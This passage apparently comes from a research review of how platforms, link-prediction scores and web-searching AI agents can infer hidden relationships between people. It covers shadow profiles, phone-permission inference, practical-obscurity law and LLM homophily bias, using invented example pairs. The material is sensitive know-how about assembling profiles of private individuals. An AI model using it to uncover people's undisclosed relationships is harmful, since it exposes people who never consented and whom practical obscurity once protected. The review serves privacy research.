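In both cases the reporters read the ties from a list rather than predicting them. But the lists were weaker evidence than they looked, because Venmo could fill them from a user's phone contacts. An entry might be a close friend or a plumber whose number the user had once saved. Working out a particular contact's relationship to Waltz would have required other sources, which an agent could look for.

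### What a platform can learn about people who never joined

A shadow profile is information that a platform holds or could infer about someone from what other people have given the platform. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* traces public awareness of shadow profiles to a Facebook bug that exposed the contact details of about 6 million users in 2013. Some users later found phone numbers on their profiles that they had never given to Facebook. The company had taken the numbers from their friends' contact lists.

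Sarigöl, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, considered people who, unlike these users, had no accounts. When a member uploads an address book, the platform can pick out the email addresses that match no account. If one of these addresses appears in many members' address books, the platform has a good deal of data about that person's friends and can use it to predict the person's traits. The researchers tested this by predicting sexual orientation with a random forest.

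In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) retraced the growth of Friendster, a social network that had closed. At each stage, he tested whether existing members' data could have predicted the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who had not yet joined. It could, and predictions improved both as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, with the two effects multiplying each other.

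Suppose a non-member has 200 contacts, 10% of people have joined the platform, and 20% of members upload their address books. The platform then receives about four address books that include this person (200 × 0.1 × 0.2). If both percentages double, it receives about 16.

Garcia told Science News that the result does not mean platforms are building such profiles. He also deliberately kept his predictions weak and general. The study is therefore good evidence only of what a platform could do.

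The Twitter study by Garcia and colleagues tested the same idea on a network that was still active. They tried to predict where each of 1,017 users lived using only friends who had joined earlier and had used Twitter's phone app, which they treated as a sign of having shared contacts. Their prediction for each user was the most common city among those friends. The median error was 69 kilometres, compared with about 6,300 for a guess based on random users, and the predicted city was correct 32% of the time. Predictions were more accurate for people with more friends already on Twitter.

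All of these "non-users" later joined, so they may differ from people who never join. The researchers also identified each person's friends from the accounts that person later mentioned at least four times, whereas Twitter would have had to rely on address books, which also list contacts such as dentists and former landlords.

Address books are the important data for finding hidden ties. A prediction that Marek is in a relationship does not identify Ines, but if a member has saved Marek's number, the platform has a record of the tie between them and doesn't need to predict it. With enough such records, the platform can also infer ties between non-members, as Horvát and colleagues found. A stranger's agent can do none of this because it never receives the address books.

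### How much friends' posts reveal

An outsider can read friends' public posts more easily than their address books. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) measured how much such posts reveal about a person who posts nothing. They used about 31 million messages from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most often. They estimated how well an ideal program could predict a user's next word from the user's own earlier messages or from those of the 15 contacts.

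The estimate starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about the next word, measured in bits. A typical user had an entropy of about 6.6 bits, which is the same uncertainty as choosing at random among 2^6.6, or roughly 97, words. A result called Fano's inequality turns this into the highest possible success rate, Π, through the equation

h = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(z − 1)

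where h is the entropy and z is the number of words in the user's vocabulary. With 6.6 bits and 5,000 words, Π is about 54%. The average across the users was 53%.

Eight or nine contacts were enough to match the limit on predictive accuracy set by the user's own messages. Extrapolating to more contacts, Bagrow and colleagues estimated a limit of 61% from contacts alone and 64% from contacts and the user together. Because the first figure is 95% of the second, they warn that leaving a platform may protect a person very little.

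The 95% figure makes the effect of real contacts look much larger than it is. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the contacts' messages with those of random users, the limit on predicting the next word was still 51%, or 80% of the 64% maximum. Most of the predictability therefore comes from ordinary English and whatever everyone is discussing that week. Real contacts added about ten percentage points to the 51%.

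Bagrow and colleagues also stress that predictability is "distinct from prediction". They calculated an upper limit on accuracy and did not build a program that reached it. *Predictability of Complex Systems* presents the work the same way. No algorithm in the study predicted anything, but Quartz reported that machine-learning algorithms "were able to predict" users' next words with up to 64% accuracy.

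Even a program that reached the ceiling would predict only words. Knowing that Ines is likely to type "weekend" after "this" does not tell an observer whom she spends the weekend with. The method also needs a list of her contacts, so an observer who hasn't yet identified her friends would not know whose posts to read. The finding that contacts with many ties of their own revealed less about the user does support a familiar idea from link prediction, much as Adamic/Adar gives less weight to a popular mutual friend.

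### What a phone reveals about its owner's circle

Radway and colleagues tested what an observer with phone permissions could infer. Their app, Priva-See, ran on the phones of 465 American adults, who agreed to share their contacts, calendar, current location and at least ten photographs. The app sent a sample of this material to language models, which returned five inferences about each person within about three minutes. These were open-weight models from 2024, and they received only ten photographs from each phone.

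Participants rated 49% of the inferences accurate, 17% somewhat accurate and 31% at least somewhat inaccurate. About 11% of the inferences concerned romantic, family or social relationships. One of these, which the participant summarised as "my sister in law is pregnant", came from a calendar entry with a name and the word "ultrasound". The sister-in-law had shared nothing with the app and could not have known that a relative's calendar would reveal her pregnancy.

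Contact lists can also show what kind of relationship two people have. The researchers kept each entry's organisation field because people often use it to record how they know someone, for instance by writing a dating app's name next to a first name. Friend lists on social networks rarely contain anything so specific.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because almost a quarter of the inferences were about "you or someone close to you", and these are much easier to get right than claims about a named person. For example, the inference that a user or someone close to them has a link to a religious community will be true of a great many users. Radway and colleagues did not show participants inferences made about somebody else, a comparison that would have revealed how many seemed accurate only because they were vague.

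Priva-See attributed information to the wrong person in 12% of its inaccuracies. In one case, it inferred that a user had a connection to a horse from photographs that actually showed the user's daughter beside it. Another 19% were mistakes about timing. Both kinds of mistake would matter when inferring relationships. For example, an old calendar full of dinners with a former partner could make that relationship look current.

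Radway and colleagues regard their accuracy as a lower bound, because companies have more data, better models and more computing power. This is plausible for what companies could infer, but a company that used many more of its guesses might not be more accurate on average, because Priva-See had already selected the five inferences it rated most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. Private data don't guarantee accuracy either. Paleka and colleagues' agent, which searched the web, made far fewer false claims, probably because it spent much longer on each person and could compare sources.

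### Practical obscurity

Much of what an agent finds was always legally public but stayed private in practice, because finding it took days of work that few people had a reason to pay for. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. It fails when searching becomes cheap, even if nobody publishes anything new. A jealous former partner or a curious employer can afford a dossier at about $100, whereas previously only a determined litigant would have paid for the search.

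The phrase comes from the US Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for a man's criminal record and argued that he had no privacy interest in it because police and courts had already made the individual entries public. The court held that a compiled record affects privacy in a way that papers scattered around the country's courthouses do not, and that the FBI did not have to release it.

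The court used similar reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long history of a phone's location. Phone records had made it cheap to follow someone for months, which was once too expensive to do often. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that people can ask Google to remove some results from searches for their names. It reasoned that a search engine lets anyone assemble a profile that would otherwise be very hard to compile.

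These decisions recognise the harm that an agent can do, but they give Ines little protection from a stranger. The first two limit what the government must release and what the police may collect. The European ruling removes a link from searches for a person's name but leaves the page online, so an agent can still reach it by another route. American courts have also been reluctant to treat collecting public pages as hacking. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that a company copying public LinkedIn profiles had probably not broken the main computer-crime law, although a lower court later held that it had breached LinkedIn's terms.

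A reasonable argument against extending the protection much further is that a rule against combining public records would also hinder journalists, creditors and people checking a new partner's history, who all rely on them. Courts have found it easier to restrict a particular file or searcher than to decide when a collection of lawfully available facts becomes too revealing.

### Which older results depend on data a stranger lacks

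Results on the strength and kind of a tie depend most on a platform's access to data. Jones and colleagues counted private messages, and the best classifier that Backstrom and Kleinberg tested used records of who had viewed whose profile. Their dispersion measure needs only friendship data, some of which a stranger could reconstruct from public friend lists, with errors wherever a list is missing.

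The Instagram studies are a less clear case, because they used public posts but needed them from thousands of people, which a stranger would now struggle to collect. Co-authorship data is the main exception, because anyone can still download the papers that Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg used. Their results therefore apply more directly than most to a stranger's agent, but only for ties that researchers have already made public by publishing together.

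The older studies also left out many of the sources that agents use, such as death notices, race results and local newspapers. Agents can also use archived copies of pages that their owners have taken down. Garcia found data on 100 million public Friendster accounts in the Internet Archive, years after many of their owners had left.

Paid services provide still more data. According to Radway and colleagues, data brokers combine government records, such as marriage records, with social media profiles and other sources. Some have sold data that only platforms and phone companies once had. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against one broker, Gravy Analytics, for selling location data linked to about a billion devices, and hackers stole much of its data soon afterwards. A buyer of location data could look for the repeated coincidences that Crandall's team found on Flickr, even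 if nobody had posted a photograph.

These sources record some relationships far better than others. Marriages, births, deaths and shared property often leave an official record, although some countries keep their registers closed. Ines and Marek are not married and own nothing together, so an agent looking for a link between them would have to rely on the relay team, the donation and the cousin's album.

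## Comparing the network that each method assumes

A link-prediction program works on a network that a researcher has already built, with one entry per person and one kind of tie. An agent's task would be different even if it had every friend list in Ines's town, because it would be working from a mass of pages. Researchers usually make six assumptions about the network, and only some of them hold for an agent.

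### What a prepared network takes for granted

Link prediction assumes a fixed and known set of people. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg even limited their set to physicists who kept publishing in the later period, which an observer in 1996 could not have known. An agent has no such list, which is mostly an advantage because it can name Jonas Weller even if it first came across him in the death notice. But an agent that reports no brother may have missed the page that mentions him, whereas a program that has scored every pair has at least covered everyone in its set.

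Language models are also too slow to consider every pair of people in a large network. *Can LLMs Predict Academic Collaboration?* (Huang and Kim, 2026) studied a network of 555,434 AI researchers in which 329.7 million unconnected pairs shared a co-author. The paper estimated that running a language model on all these pairs would take 976,000 hours of processor time.

Each entry in the network should also stand for one person. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg identified authors by first initial and surname, and judged the resulting errors minor. If "J. Weller" is really two physicists, one with four co-authors and the other with six, merging them gives 24 pairs of people a common neighbour they don't have, but that may not be enough to put any of these pairs at the top of the list. An agent can't assume it has identified people correctly either, and a mistake matters more in its case, because one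 wrong match would make its claim about Hanna and Jonas false.

Most scores treat every tie as current and of the same kind. An agent can't assume this, because web pages mix relationships of every kind and age. Dates can be valuable, as in the dossier where Paleka and colleagues' agent found two overlapping relationships. They can also mislead, because a wedding page may stay online long after a divorce.

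Scores based on common neighbours need enough visible ties around both people. In Huang and Kim's networks, 79% to 83% of new collaborations joined researchers with no co-author in common. The share was 87% to 91% for researchers with one earlier co-author, and 40% to 51% for those with at least 1,000. An agent can work without those ties, but it needs pages to read, and people with few recorded ties probably appear on few pages too.

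An agent depends on triadic closure as much as any program does when it infers a relationship from shared friends. But if a page states the relationship, the agent can find it even when the two people have no friends in common.

The remaining assumption is that prominent people do not distort the sample. This assumption often fails in link prediction, which is why preferential attachment does so well on standard tests. Aiyappa and colleagues found that programs relied less on popularity when trained on a sample corrected for it. To address the problem, Rahman and Backes removed the most-followed and least-followed tenths of Instagram accounts, so their results don't cover the least-followed users. The assumption also fails for agents, since prominent people appear on far more pages. Researchers can correct a sample of pairs for popularity, but they can't supply the missing pages about an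 obscure person.

### Four pairs, scored and searched

The pairs in this table are invented. Each friend Nadia and Piotr share has 150 friends, and each friend Rosa and Samir share has 100. The program predicts a tie when the Adamic/Adar score is above 2. The agent reads pages but has no friend lists.

| Pair and real relationship | Shared visible friends | Adamic/Adar | Pages that name both | Who finds the tie |
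|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila and Oskar, a secret couple | 0 | 0 | A guesthouse's post of 3 May 2025 thanks them for spending their anniversary there | Agent only |
| Nadia and Piotr, colleagues | 40 | 8.0 | None | Program only |
| Rosa and Samir, cousins | 12 | 2.6 | A family-reunion page lists them as cousins | Both |
| Yuki and Viktor, friends who met in hospital in 1998 and talk by phone | 0 | 0 | None | Neither |

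Lowering the cutoff would not help the program find Leila and Oskar. They have the same score as two strangers, so a cutoff low enough to include them would include almost every pair. The agent can learn from the guesthouse's post that the tie exists, what kind it is, and a date for it, if it matches both names to the right people.

Nadia and Piotr do not mention their employer online, so the agent has no reason to connect them. Their 40 shared friends make a tie very likely, although the link prediction score does not show that they are colleagues. The agent could count the shared friends itself if it opened their friend lists, but it would then be doing link prediction.

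The program's results set neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an agent can find. An agent can find Leila and Oskar's tie, which the program misses, and can miss Nadia and Piotr's, which the program finds. A published success rate for one method therefore doesn't determine the rate for the other. Even if each method finds 50 of 100 ties, they could find the same 50 or all 100 between them. Both methods can also miss the same tie, as they do with Yuki and Viktor's friendship.

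How much the methods overlap depends on how people hide their relationships. Both methods may easily detect a couple who only leave a profile entry blank. A couple who separate their friends but forget about the guesthouse resemble Leila and Oskar, and a couple who are careful about everything resemble Yuki and Viktor.

### A language model and a score on the same pairs

Huang and Kim compared the two kinds of evidence on real people, though without an agent. They gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight language model, profiles of two AI researchers and asked whether the two would write a paper together. The profiles listed names, institutions, research topics, and paper and citation counts. The model could not search the web and was given no information about the network.

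The main test covered 5,000 pairs from each of three periods between 2004 and 2023. Each pair shared a co-author but had not yet written together, and 68 of the 15,000 later did. The table shows which method predicted these 68 collaborations.

| | Model predicted it | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Adamic/Adar predicted it** | 35 | 1 |
| **Adamic/Adar missed it** | 27 | 5 |

All four combinations occurred, but the table makes the model look better than it was. Huang and Kim set the Adamic/Adar cutoff at the median score of the real collaborations, so the method was bound to miss about half of them. The model also predicted collaborations for between 60% and 90% of the pairs who never collaborated. Random guesses at that rate would have found between 19 and 29 of the 32 collaborations that Adamic/Adar missed, and the model found 27.

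AUC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on these cutoffs. The model's AUC was 0.71 in the earliest period and 0.78 in the next, higher than that of counting common neighbours (0.68 and 0.72) but lower than that of resource allocation (0.81 and 0.88). Profiles therefore contain information about who will collaborate, but a good network score was more informative for people who already share a contact.

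In a second test, with equal numbers of collaborating and non-collaborating pairs, the model reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.66 and no network score exceeded 0.54. The network scores probably did worse than in the first test because Huang and Kim drew the pairs from set bands of Adamic/Adar scores, which would leave little difference in that score between ties and non-ties. They suggest instead that the rarity of real ties had inflated the first test's results for the network scores, but it can't have, because AUC does not depend on the base rate.

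The most relevant result for Leila and Oskar concerns researchers with no co-author in common. Adamic/Adar gives all such pairs a score of zero, while the model had an AUC of 0.65 in one period and 0.87 in another. But each of these tests contained only one real collaboration among 500 pairs, so the 0.65 means only that the pair who collaborated ranked above about 65% of the others. Multiplying the two researchers' citation counts gave AUCs of 0.88 and 0.94, which suggests that prominence explains much of the model's performance.

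The model may also have had some of the answers, because the profiles dated from 2024 and a researcher's listed topics could reflect the papers that the model was supposed to predict. Huang and Kim could limit the other details to the right period but not the topics, which were the most useful part of the profile. Removing the topics lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.08.

### Whether a model would invent ties between similar people

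The social networks that language models generate reflect strong assumptions about who befriends whom. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) gave models descriptions of 50 invented Americans. In one version, the model played each person in turn and picked friends from a list. In another, it was also given the friendships chosen so far. The networks from the second version closely resembled eight real friendship networks in density, clustering and connectedness.

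Politics was the exception. In GPT-3.5's networks, ties between Democrats and Republicans were 82% rarer than under random choice in the first version and 66% rarer in the second, compared with 47% in a study of real Twitter users. The other five models showed even stronger political homophily, and GPT-4o produced no ties between the parties. The bias persisted when the researchers shuffled age, race, gender and religion so that they no longer correlated with party. However, the models seemed to understate homophily by race and religion.

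Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, found the same political bias in newer models from the GPT-4.1 family. They generated 192 networks among the same 50 invented people. In all four languages tested, ties within a party were 57% to 79% more common than expected by chance. Religion mattered much more when the instructions were in Hindi. When the model created the whole network at once, age usually replaced politics as the strongest influence. An agent's guess about who knows whom might therefore depend on the language of the request.

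The models also produced too much triadic closure. In the networks that Kilaru and colleagues compared with real ones, two friends of the same person were friends with each other 61% of the time on average, compared with 45% in real networks. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024) reports that models favoured people with shared contacts and people with many existing ties. When the researchers assigned traits at random, a shared favourite colour influenced the models' choices about as much as a shared hobby did.

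These experiments do not show that an agent would invent ties. When a model chooses friends for invented people, there are no facts to contradict its choices, and predicting that two people would get on is different from claiming that they have met. Huang and Kim's test comes closer, because the model wrongly answered yes for most of the real pairs who never collaborated. But it had to answer from two short profiles, whereas an agent that must cite a page for every relationship has less room to guess.

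The bias could still matter when the page is ambiguous. Suppose the agent finds two men with the same name as the Oskar in the guesthouse's post. One supports Leila's party and the other the opposing party, and the rest of the evidence fits both equally well. On Twitter, a tie to a particular person was about 2.7 times as likely if that person supported the same party. The networks from Chang and colleagues imply a ratio of 5.0 or 10.3, depending on the version. The table shows the agent's conclusion under each ratio, before and after it finds a detail that would be 100 times as likely if the right man were the one who supports the opposing party.

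| Source of the ratio | Chance given to the man from Leila's party | Chance given to the other man after the new detail |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 73% | 97% |
| Model that saw earlier friendships | 83% | 95% |
| Model that saw only the list of people | 91% | 91% |

The bias should do little harm to claims about well-documented families, because strong evidence largely overcomes it. It would do the most harm where only one or two weak clues exist, as is usual with a hidden tie. A reader with the same expectations would also find the resulting claim plausible.

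A model with this bias could also overlook real ties between dissimilar people. The one collaboration that Adamic/Adar predicted and Huang and Kim's model missed was between researchers with no listed topics in common. No study described here measured how often an agent given real pages invents ties between similar people or misses ties between dissimilar ones.

### Using a score to decide what to check

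An agent could combine the two methods by recording which people appear together on the pages it has read, treating these appearances as ties, and scoring the pairs that have not appeared together. It would use high scores to decide which pair to investigate next, but would not include them in the final report as findings. This might lead it to check Nadia and Piotr even though no page had mentioned them together.

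A network built in this way would be badly distorted. If the agent began with Nadia, most of the people it found would have her as a common neighbour, whether or not they knew each other. A race-results page would link every runner to every other, and a local politician who appears in many newspaper photographs would seem to know much of the town. The agent would also have to avoid using the same page in both the score and the check.

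There are theoretical reasons to expect some benefit. *Revisiting Link Prediction* (2023) models each member of a network as a point in a hidden space, where nearby points are more likely to have a tie. It proves that, for a given bound on the distance between two points, more common neighbours go with less similar attributes. The two kinds of evidence can therefore pick out different pairs, but they need not conflict in general. Across Huang and Kim's pairs, the model's estimates rose slightly with the Adamic/Adar score.

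Some studies have measured the gain on networks whose nodes carry text. In *Bridging Semantics and Structure*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that combines common neighbours, the similarity of two nodes' texts, and information passed along the network. They tested it on networks of research papers and products. The table shows the percentage of hidden links in three networks of papers that ranked in the top 50 when compared with non-links.

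| Network | Best method using only links | Best method using only text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.7 | 93.4 | 99.9 |
| PubMed | 69.8 | 79.9 | 91.7 |
| Arxiv 2023 | 65.7 | 83.2 | 89.2 |

The combination outperformed text alone in all three networks, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Its advantage was less consistent at the top of the list. On PubMed, the older program SEAL did better on mean reciprocal rank, a measure that gives most credit for ranking a real link first. Joining a language model to a graph neural network was not enough by itself, since several such combinations did no better than the language model alone.

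These gains may not carry over to personal relationships. Papers on the same subject have similar abstracts and often cite each other, whereas Leila and Oskar may write about different things. Nobody had concealed a citation, either. The closest equivalent for people is Rahman and Backes's Instagram study, in which adding visible friendships to the evidence from posts helped only slightly.

The form in which an agent receives network information may matter as much as whether it receives it. Huang and Kim added network scores to the profiles in a pilot test on 550 pairs, and the model's AUC fell from 0.55 to 0.49. They conclude that the model focused on the numbers instead of reasoning from the profiles, and that the two methods should run separately. This is weak evidence, because both results are close to guessing and chance alone could easily move each by 0.02 or 0.03. *'Hello, World!'*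 (2025) reports the opposite effect when models received information about a node's neighbours in words. Its method beat the alternatives, including one that used only the node's own text, in 10 of 12 tests. The tests involved predicting links between papers, books and web pages, and sorting these items into categories. An agent might therefore make better use of a description of Nadia and Piotr's shared friends than of a score of 8.0 alone.

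No study appears to have measured how much scoring helps an agent investigate real people. Huang and Kim propose using Adamic/Adar for pairs who share a contact and a language model for the rest, but did not test this.

A fair test would compare the program alone, the agent alone and the agent with the program, using the same people and data. The agent alone would also need the friend lists, since otherwise any improvement from adding the program might come from the lists and not the scoring. Researchers could also test the agent with scores shuffled among the pairs. If it did just as well, the benefit would come from having a shortlist of any kind.

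All versions would also need the same budget, including the cost of collecting the network. Paleka and colleagues' agent did much better with more money, so a combined agent could look better just because it spent more.

The test would also need pairs of people known to have no relationship, including some who share a party, an employer or a surname, because an agent is most likely to invent relationships between such people. The researchers should report results separately for pairs with and without shared contacts, since an average could hide a large gain for pairs like Nadia and Piotr and none for pairs like Leila and Oskar.

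Recruiting the right pairs would be the hardest part. A volunteer who reveals a secret relationship to the researchers also reveals the other person's secret, so both people would have to consent. A couple could agree together, but a volunteer who wanted to include an estranged father or a former lover would have to contact that person first.
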